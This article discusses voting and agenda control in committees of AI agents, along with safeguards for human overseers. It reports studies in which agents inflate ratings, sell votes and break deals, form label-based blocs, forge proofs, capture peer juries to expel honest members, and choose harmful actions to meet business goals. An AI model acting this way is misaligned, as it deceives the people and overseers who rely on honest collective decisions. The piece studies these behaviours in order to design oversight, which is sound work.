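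The researchers varied what the agent stood to gain, the quality of the candidates (which affected how useful manipulation would be), and the agent's instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it. They measured how much higher the agent rated its own candidate than comparable ones in the first private round. On a standardised scale, the average effect was 0.60 for candidate quality, 0.33 for the instructions and 0.18 for the incentive. These averages ignore the direction of each effect, so they show which conditions affected the ratings but not how much an honesty instruction reduced the bias.

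The pattern was different in other tasks. In a game where agents contribute to a common pool, the instructions had the largest effect and task difficulty the smallest. Zaman and colleagues suggest that instructions and incentives matter most when agents can mislead others about what they will do, while difficulty matters most when agents can distort facts. They developed this explanation from five tasks, then used it to predict the pattern in a sixth. All six models fitted the prediction.

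How much a model manipulated in one task also barely predicted how much it manipulated in another. When Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each task, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product.

The main measure covers one agent's ratings before any discussion, so it doesn't show how often the committee chose the wrong candidate. But it points to a weakness of range voting. If five agents' ratings count equally, an agent that inflates a rating by 10 points raises the average by 2, which can be enough to decide a close contest. Range voting was usually the most accurate rule in the medical study, but the agents there had no stake in the diagnosis.

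### Elections with private deals

Agents can also try to influence one another's votes. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a 20-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. A manager could fine or reward the others. The agents elected the manager by plurality every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages in which candidates could offer deals. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own earnings.

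In one experiment, the researchers varied whether the manager received a salary of five tokens per round. All five agents in each group ran on the same model.

| Model | Private deal offers without a salary | Private deal offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
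| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The figures are offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round. Three models that had made no deals began offering them once the job was paid, so a test without a salary would have missed this behaviour.

Across the experiments, both sides kept their word in only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from promise to reward. The voter broke 39 percent of them, and the manager broke 33 percent.

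Selling a vote isn't quite the same as misreporting a preference. An agent that wants tokens may really prefer the candidate that has promised it the most, so the deal changes its preference and it then votes sincerely. But selling votes is just as damaging to a committee that is supposed to pool judgements about who would manage well, because the votes no longer reflect those judgements.

Incumbent managers almost never lost. In groups whose agents all used the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections, and mixed groups replaced their manager in only 4 of 48 elections. Some agents voted against the incumbent, but they split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent won with the largest share. With five voters, two votes are enough to win if the other three go to different candidates.

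Opponents of the incumbent could have gained by uniting behind one challenger, as the three agents in the software committee can by voting for "test first". They didn't, but this is weak evidence against strategic voting. Seyedin and colleagues don't report how each agent ranked the candidates, so some of the votes for challengers may have been sincere, from agents that were content with the incumbent as a second choice. They also ran each setup only five times, gave no measure of variation with their averages, and used models that were old by late 2026.

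Private channels can also influence agents that already hold power. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) gave leaders the job of punishing members who contributed too little. Leaders running on some models changed their punishments for private gain, despite prompts to put the group's welfare first. Making these private dealings visible helped in some settings, but it left the group worse off in most settings where one agent was trying to exploit the leader.

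### Instructions and labels

Small changes to a prompt can shift agents' votes even when nobody offers a deal. In the fishery experiment, agents voted on laws that could remove members. Rehm found that one sentence of framing changed how willing they were to sacrifice others or themselves.

A label can have a similar effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. The group succeeded if at least 75 percent of the agents backed one candidate within 20 rounds. No agent had a private goal or gained anything if a candidate from its own model family won.

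The researchers ran each group with family names hidden, with the true names shown, and with the names shuffled among the agents. They looked for blocs of agents that tended to vote alike after contacting one another, and scored how closely these blocs matched the family names. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Family names shown to the agents | Match between blocs and labels in leader elections |
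|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True names | 0.24 to 0.53 |
| Shuffled names | 0.18 to 0.35 |

For groups that saw no names, the score compares the blocs with the agents' real families. The blocs matched the displayed names even when those names were false, so the models weren't just recognising the writing style of their own family. Colours had the same effect as family names.

Hiding the labels removed the blocs. When true names were shown, leader elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens. The success rate was also 4 percent lower in groups of nine and 14 percent lower in groups of twelve.

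In the earlier game about shared tokens, Seyedin and colleagues revealed each agent's model family and saw no change in contributions to the pot. The two results don't really conflict, because that experiment measured contributions rather than votes. Every agent in it also came from a different family, so no agent could side with another from its own family.

Del Giudice and colleagues observed bloc voting but not strategic voting, since the agents had no preferences to misreport. The blocs still matter when counting votes, because three agents that follow a shared label are closer to one voter with three votes than to three independent judges.

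### Captured juries

A coordinated bloc can do far more damage when its votes decide who stays in the group. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a Google DeepMind paper of December 4, 2026. A hundred agents, most running on Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

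When agents had no means of enforcement, 44 to 50 percent of all proofs were fraudulent. When they could review one another's work and impose sanctions through juries, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent. But a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over peer juries and use them to remove honest members. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted such takeovers better, according to EconoTimes.

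Half is a dangerous share for a bloc to hold. Suppose a program draws juries of five at random from 100 agents and a simple majority decides. A bloc of 30 agents would control about 16 percent of juries, and a bloc of 50 would control half. If the bloc of 50 then expelled ten honest agents without losing any of its own, it would control about 60 percent. Each honest agent it expels makes it more likely to control the next jury, which doesn't happen in a committee with fixed members.

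The result shows what a bloc can do once it has formed, but not how likely agents are to form one. An earlier DeepMind experiment gives some idea of how agents behave without such a plan. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that also worked on 71 conjectures. One agent found a way to cheat, and the whole problem set was gone within 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing others, boycotting them or filing complaints. The instruction not to cheat therefore restrained most of the agents but didn't protect the group's work.

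### When strategic votes improve a decision

Strategic voting can serve an agent's own interests, sometimes at the group's expense. It can also help the whole group when agents want the same thing but have different information.

Suppose nine agents must vote on whether to deploy a piece of software. They all want to deploy it if it works and hold it back if it is faulty. The two cases are equally likely, and deploying faulty software is as bad as holding back working software. Each agent runs its own test, which gives a warning 80 percent of the time if the software is faulty and 60 percent if it works. The agents can't compare results before they vote. These percentages come from an example in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023).

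If every agent votes according to its own test, five warnings are enough to hold the software back. Even good software produces more than five warnings on average, so the committee usually rejects it.

A strategic agent recognizes that its vote matters only if the other eight are split 4–4. If those eight are following their tests, such a split is about five times as likely when the software is fine as when it isn't. The agent's own warning is weaker evidence than that, so it should vote to deploy even if its test gave a warning. If every agent always did this, the votes would contain no information from the tests. The voting pattern is stable when no agent could improve the decision by changing its own strategy. In that pattern, agents with a warning vote to hold back about 79 percent of the time, and agents without one always vote to deploy.

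The table shows how often a committee would decide correctly, with the probabilities worked out from these assumptions.

| How the committee decides | 9 agents, software faulty | 9 agents, software fine | 101 agents, software faulty | 101 agents, software fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents follow their own tests, majority wins | 98 percent | 27 percent | nearly 100 percent | 2 percent |
| Agents vote strategically, majority wins | 80 percent | 56 percent | 94 percent | 91 percent |
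| Agents follow their own tests, higher threshold for holding back | 74 percent | 77 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent |

As a committee grows, it becomes almost certain to reject good software if its agents simply vote according to the test results, but it judges both good and bad software more accurately if they vote strategically.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for votes between two options. When no group of agents can gain appreciably by changing their votes together, the committee chooses the option that a majority would choose if it knew the facts, with a probability that approaches 100 percent as the committee grows. The agents can have different goals, and some may prefer one option whatever the facts, as long as neither camp of committed voters can decide the vote alone. If each agent simply votes according to its own information, the committee reaches the same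 result only if the threshold suits that information.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers three or more options and voters who already know what they prefer. With two options and settled preferences, an agent can never gain by misreporting its preference under majority rule. For the same reason, a self-interested agent that vetoes a bad offer is voting sincerely.

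The last row of the table suggests that changing the threshold is an easier remedy than strategic voting. If the agents report their tests honestly and the program holds the software back only after seven warnings out of nine, or 72 out of 101, the committee does better on average than with strategic votes. Strategic voting partly makes up for a badly chosen threshold, but a designer who knows how often the tests give false warnings can correct it directly. Agents that can share their test results before voting have even less need for strategy.

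The proof also assumes that agents receive independent information and know how reliable it is. Nine copies of one model that read the same test report don't have independent information. Han and colleagues didn't study AI systems, so their work doesn't show whether language models would reason this way about a tied vote.

### What strategic voters do to an agenda setter

Strategic voters can counter some of the agenda setter's influence. A setter that wants to deploy can put all three options to a plurality vote and rely on the other five agents to split. If those five can talk and trust each other, they can agree on "test first" and win 5–4. Under instant runoff, the agents that favour deployment can vote strategically to make "test first" win. In both cases "test first" is the Condorcet winner but would have lost if everyone had voted sincerely. Agents that look ahead in a fixed series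 of pairwise votes can similarly avoid an outcome that everyone likes less than another, but looking ahead doesn't stop a setter that can keep revising its proposal.

But strategic voters need to know how the others will vote, and the setter may control that information. For example, the coordinating program could take a straw poll before the plurality vote and decide who sees the result.

| Who sees the straw poll | What those agents do | Winner |
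|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Vote sincerely | deploy |
| Only the three that favour "hand to a person" | Vote for "test first" | test first |
| Only the two that favour "test first" | Vote for "hand to a person" | hand to a person |

The setter can get any of the three outcomes by choosing which agents see an accurate poll, without changing the options, their order or the counting rule. This wouldn't work on sincere agents, who would vote the same way whatever they learned. Showing the poll to all nine agents would take this choice away from the setter, but the five opponents would still have to agree on which group gives way.

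It is unclear whether agents would unite against a setter, but the closest evidence suggests they may not. In the leader elections, the challengers split the opposition even though agents could make speeches and send private messages before every vote. A setter facing agents like these could protect its favourite by adding more rivals to the ballot.

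## What should people who oversee such committees check?

A person who oversees an agent committee usually sees a count of the votes. The count is weak evidence of what the agents would have chosen, because it covers only the options on the ballot. The overseer also needs to know where those options came from and whether a different ballot would have changed the result.

### What a vote count leaves out

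Suppose the coordinating program gives the nine agents only two options, "deploy now" and "deploy tonight". All nine prefer tonight, when fewer people use the software, so the log records a 9–0 vote. But five of the nine would rather not deploy at all, and the ballot didn't include that option.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had a panel of three language models fact-check claims by majority vote. For 150 of the claims, the dataset's label was "conflicting", because some of the evidence supported the claim and some contradicted it. The panel could choose "conflicting" but still ruled for one side on 18.7 percent of these claims, although the prompt described the option in detail, told the judges not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. Adding a missing option to a ballot may therefore not be enough to make agents use it. Xu has not independently confirmed the dataset's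 labels.

The judges' confidence did not show when a verdict left out a qualification. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but added a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel still rejected the claim, with an average confidence of 96 percent.

Asking a separate question worked better. Xu asked several newer models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them gave usable results. They reported a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and in fewer than 12 percent of the cases where picking a side was right. An overseer could adapt this by asking each agent, separately from the vote, whether an option missing from the ballot would fit the case better.

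### Approving options that an AI system drafted

In many systems a person makes the final decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have, from operator to observer. The fourth is "approver". An approver who picks one of three plans drafted by a program has the same problem as the nine agents with two ways to deploy. If the three drafts are similar, they narrow the choice even if they aren't meant to mislead. If the program offers just one plan, the approver is in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who will accept a poor proposal if the fallback is worse.

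*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why approvers often fail to notice such problems. People who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce more plans, messages and tool calls than anyone can read, and parts of the process may be hidden or disappear before a person looks. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This effect, called anchoring, is especially serious when a program drafts the ballot, because the approver may never think of an option that the program left out.

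Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and train them to notice fatigue. When a program drafts the ballot, a useful pause would be for the approver to write down two or three options before opening the program's list. If any of them are missing from the list, the approver can ask why.

Nobody can check every action an agent takes. Under Singapore's government framework for AI agents, organisations should define the points at which a person must approve an action. The framework lists four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For a committee, one of these points should come before the vote, while a person can still change the ballot. Where agents from several organisations take part, whoever runs the coordinating program should be responsible for oversight, because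 only that operator can see every option the program received, merged or dropped.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent law on this subject, also covers systems outside the EU if people use their outputs in the EU. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. The list doesn't require that overseers be shown the options a system rejected, although a recommendation is hard to interpret without knowing the alternatives.

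Many agent committees will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A committee that decides school admissions would probably qualify, while one that decides when to release an ordinary app probably wouldn't. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules will suit agents even then, because developers build agents to work largely without people.

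### Whom people hold responsible

An experiment with human committees suggests that people blame a bad decision on whoever chose the options, as well as on the members who voted for it. *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution* (Caputo and Duch, 2024) reports on 60 people who played in groups of six, with three deciders and three recipients. The possible splits gave each decider 9 points and each recipient 1, or 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. One decider, picked at random, chose which two of these splits to put to a vote. All three deciders then voted in turn, and the recipients could pay to take points away from any of them.

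The table shows the average number of points that recipients took away.

| Splits on the ballot | Proposer who voted for the fairer split | Other decider who voted for the fairer split | Proposer who voted for the less fair split | Other decider who voted for the less fair split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 and 7–3 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| 9–1 and 5–5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 7–3 and 5–5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

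Proposers who kept the equal split off the ballot lost about four times as many points as other deciders who cast the same fair vote. When the equal split was on the ballot, being the proposer made no clear difference. Recipients also didn't single out the pivotal voter, whose vote settled the result, although they did in an earlier experiment without proposers.

The recipients could judge the proposer because they knew all three splits and saw which one was missing. People affected by an AI committee rarely have that information. They may blame the agents that voted, or the person who approved the result, even though the drafting program had already narrowed the options. The experiment involved only people and small sums, so it is evidence about how people assign blame, but not about how an agent committee or a court would.

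### Six safeguards

An overseer can't remove the agenda setter's power altogether, because someone has to decide what goes on the ballot. But several safeguards can limit that power or make its use visible.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log rejected and unproposed options | A vote count that hides what the agents wanted | More for the overseer to read |
| Let any agent add an option and restart the vote | A setter that leaves out a popular option | Delay, near-copies and unsafe proposals |
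| Always offer "do nothing" and "ask a person" | A ballot with only bad options | Unfinished tasks and more work for people |
| Fix the rule and weights before the options are known | A setter that picks the count that suits it | A rule that may fit some cases badly |
| Rerun the vote with options dropped or reordered | A result that depends on the ballot's design | More computing and some false alarms |
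| Separate the drafter of options from the counter of votes | One program that controls both | More parts to build and maintain |

### Logging and reopening the ballot

A useful log records every option an agent suggested, what the program did with it, and each agent's full ranking. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, for example, only the record of requests showed that the agent blocking a deal had asked for a better one. Full rankings let an overseer check for a Condorcet winner or a majority cycle.

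Logging doesn't change the decision by itself, and a long log gives overseers more to read when they already have too much. To limit the reading, the program could highlight just the options that an agent requested but that never came to a vote. The log still can't contain an option that no agent thought of. The bargaining study used its records to explain failures afterwards, so it doesn't show whether an overseer with such a log would have prevented them.

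A stronger safeguard is to let the agents reopen the ballot. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system in which four different models can each vote for an existing answer or add a new one. A new answer cancels all the votes already cast, and the agents reconsider the longer list. Once they have all voted, the answer with the most votes wins.

Letting agents add options takes away a setter's power to keep a popular option off the list, but it allows other kinds of manipulation. An agent whose answer is losing could add another answer just to cancel the vote. The system forbids duplicate answers, but a reworded copy might still get through and split the vote. Limiting how many options each agent may add would reduce both problems.

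The designer also keeps some control over the result, because the system breaks ties by the order in which they configured the agents. After the vote, the winning agent writes a final answer that draws on all the other answers, so the committee never votes on the text the user receives. An overseer should check that this text still matches the winning option.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the system got 87.4 percent right and its best single model got 85.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5 percent of the questions, so in most of the system's errors the committee rejected an available right answer, which reopening the ballot can't fix.

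Tian and colleagues never ran the system without restarts, so their results don't show how much the restarts helped. They did test what happens when agents can see the votes so far, and the answer that received the first vote then won 67.8 percent of the time, up from 54.1 percent. Showing which model had written each answer raised the share of ties from 14.1 to 23.2 percent, because agents voted for their own answers more often. A committee that uses restarts should therefore hide the votes and the authorship of each answer until voting is over.

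### Offering "do nothing" and "ask a person"

These two options protect agents from having to choose the least bad item on a bad list. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the first on 12 models working alone, in 144 simulated tasks with risky tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Telling an agent that it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling it to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34 percent of tasks with the first instruction and 72 percent with the second. Putting "do nothing" on the ballot therefore works much better if agents are also told when to choose it. The option can also do harm if inaction has bad consequences, because a bad fallback makes a bad proposal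 easier to pass.

An agent should choose "ask a person" when the average loss from acting would be greater than the loss from taking up the person's time. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, a wrong action causes a loss of *W*, and asking causes a loss of *L*. The average loss from acting is then (1 − *p*) × *W*, so the agent should ask if *p* is below 1 − *L*/*W*. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent likely to be right.

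Models don't follow this rule reliably unless someone trains or instructs them to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5 mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, and GPT-5 nano when it was about 91 percent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted where it would switch. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more time to reason, it made the better choice by that measure 87.1 percent of the time, up from 64.7 percent.

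Some agents hardly ever escalate a decision. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali (2026) had two small models review another agent's decisions and keep, replace or escalate each one. Neither model escalated once in 288 reviews. That was defensible in principle, because they had all the information they needed, but one of them replaced every correct decision it saw with a worse one.

None of these tests involved a committee, where the number of agents needed to call in a person also matters. Suppose each of nine agents independently asks for a person in 20 percent of cases. The committee then calls in a person in 2 percent of cases if a majority must ask, 26 percent if three requests are enough, and 87 percent if one is enough. Counting these requests separately from the main vote also keeps "ask a person" from splitting the votes of agents that oppose a risky action. In the original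 nine-agent vote, three agents put "hand to a person" first and lost to "deploy". Their three requests would have stopped the release if three had been enough to call in a person.

### Fixing the rule, rerunning the vote and separating the roles

Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff each pick a different winner from the nine agents' rankings, so a setter that chooses the rule after seeing the rankings also chooses the winner. A designer can prevent this by fixing the rule, the weights, the threshold, the tie-break and the test for merging similar options before anyone knows what the options are. If the rule works badly for some decisions, the designer can change it for future votes but not for the current one.

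Models seem able to follow a fixed rule, since Du found that they applied a stated rule correctly every time. But whoever writes the options may still be able to predict the agents' rankings by asking copies of them, and can then write options that will win under the fixed rule.

Rerunning the vote can reveal that kind of tailoring. In the simplest version, the program removes one losing option at a time from the stored rankings and counts again, without collecting new votes. In the nine-agent committee under plurality, removing either loser changes the winner from "deploy", so the overseer would get a warning from both recounts. But a recount assumes that the agents would rank the remaining options the same way. To test that, the program has to ask them again with the shorter list. It can also give each agent the options in its own random order during the same rerun, but doing this in a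 separate rerun makes it easier to tell which change mattered.

Some models, such as Jev, give varying answers even when the ballot stays the same. The program should therefore also repeat the original vote unchanged. It should treat a different result as a warning only if the winner changes more often when the ballot is changed than when the same vote is repeated.

A setter that can choose which run counts can also use reruns to cheat. The designer should decide beforehand that the first vote stands unless the reruns disagree, in which case a person decides. The reruns would take little work for a short ballot, since a committee with four options has only three losers to remove. Reruns can't reveal an option that was left off every ballot.

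The last safeguard is to have one program draft the options and another count the votes. Counting takes only a few lines of ordinary code, which an overseer can rerun on the stored votes. The separation helps most if the drafter can't see the agents' rankings while it writes the options. If the same language model does both jobs under two names, the separation may achieve little, because both programs could favour the same option. A compromised coordinating program can override the voters (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *MADBench*, 2026), so the votes should be stored where that program can't change them.

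### The case for a restricted ballot

Most of these safeguards let more options onto the ballot or reveal which ones are missing, but some options should be left off. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that many models would choose a harmful action to achieve a business goal, even though they recognised the harm. On a scale where 1 means that the option serving the goal is much more harmful than the alternative and 4 is neutral, people gave the harmful cases an average of 2.14 and the models gave them between 1.07 and 2.99. If agents can recognise a harmful option and still choose it, letting them vote on it offers little protection.

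Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a philosophical case for setting limits in advance. Their example is an AI assistant that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. The assistant saves her little time if she approves every reply, but she may discover a breach of confidentiality too late if she only reviews general patterns. They propose that she decide beforehand what the assistant may do and when it must stop and ask, then inspect its records and revise the rules. They argue that this can count as human oversight under Article 14. They also hold her answerable for the results even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

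Such rules can give a false sense of control. The person may have written the wrong rule, the software may translate it badly, the agent may not follow it, or perhaps nobody inspects the records properly. A restriction also blocks good options along with bad ones, and Fuad Ali measured this loss.

In his experiment, an agent had to pick from seven policies the one that served everyone as well as possible without breaking a limit that protected one group. A reviewer could then propose a replacement. Under the open rule, any replacement took effect. Under the restricted rule, a replacement took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the limit and the new one didn't.

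Under the open rule, one reviewer, Mistral Small, worsened all 48 decisions that were already the best available. It also turned 30 of 48 acceptable but inferior decisions into the best one and made five others break the limit. The restricted rule prevented all of the damage and all 30 improvements.

Which rule is better therefore depends on how good the original decisions are. In a second task, choosing public projects, Fuad Ali calculated the break-even point for original decisions that already respected the limits. With Qwen3-8B as the reviewer, the restricted rule produced the best available decision more often only if at least 46 percent of those original decisions were already the best available. With Mistral Small, the threshold was 68 percent. Both models are small, and stronger reviewers would probably spoil fewer good decisions, which would weaken the case for restricting reviewers.

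A designer can combine open proposals with a fixed safety filter. Any agent may add an option, but the coordinating program removes those that break rules a person wrote before the agents saw the case. A rule such as "no release to all users without a completed test" would remove "deploy" but still allow a release to one user in a hundred. The filter should also apply to the program's own proposals, and the log should show each option removed and the rule it broke. An overseer can then see when a safety rule has blocked a sensible plan, or when someone is using the rule to remove a rival option.
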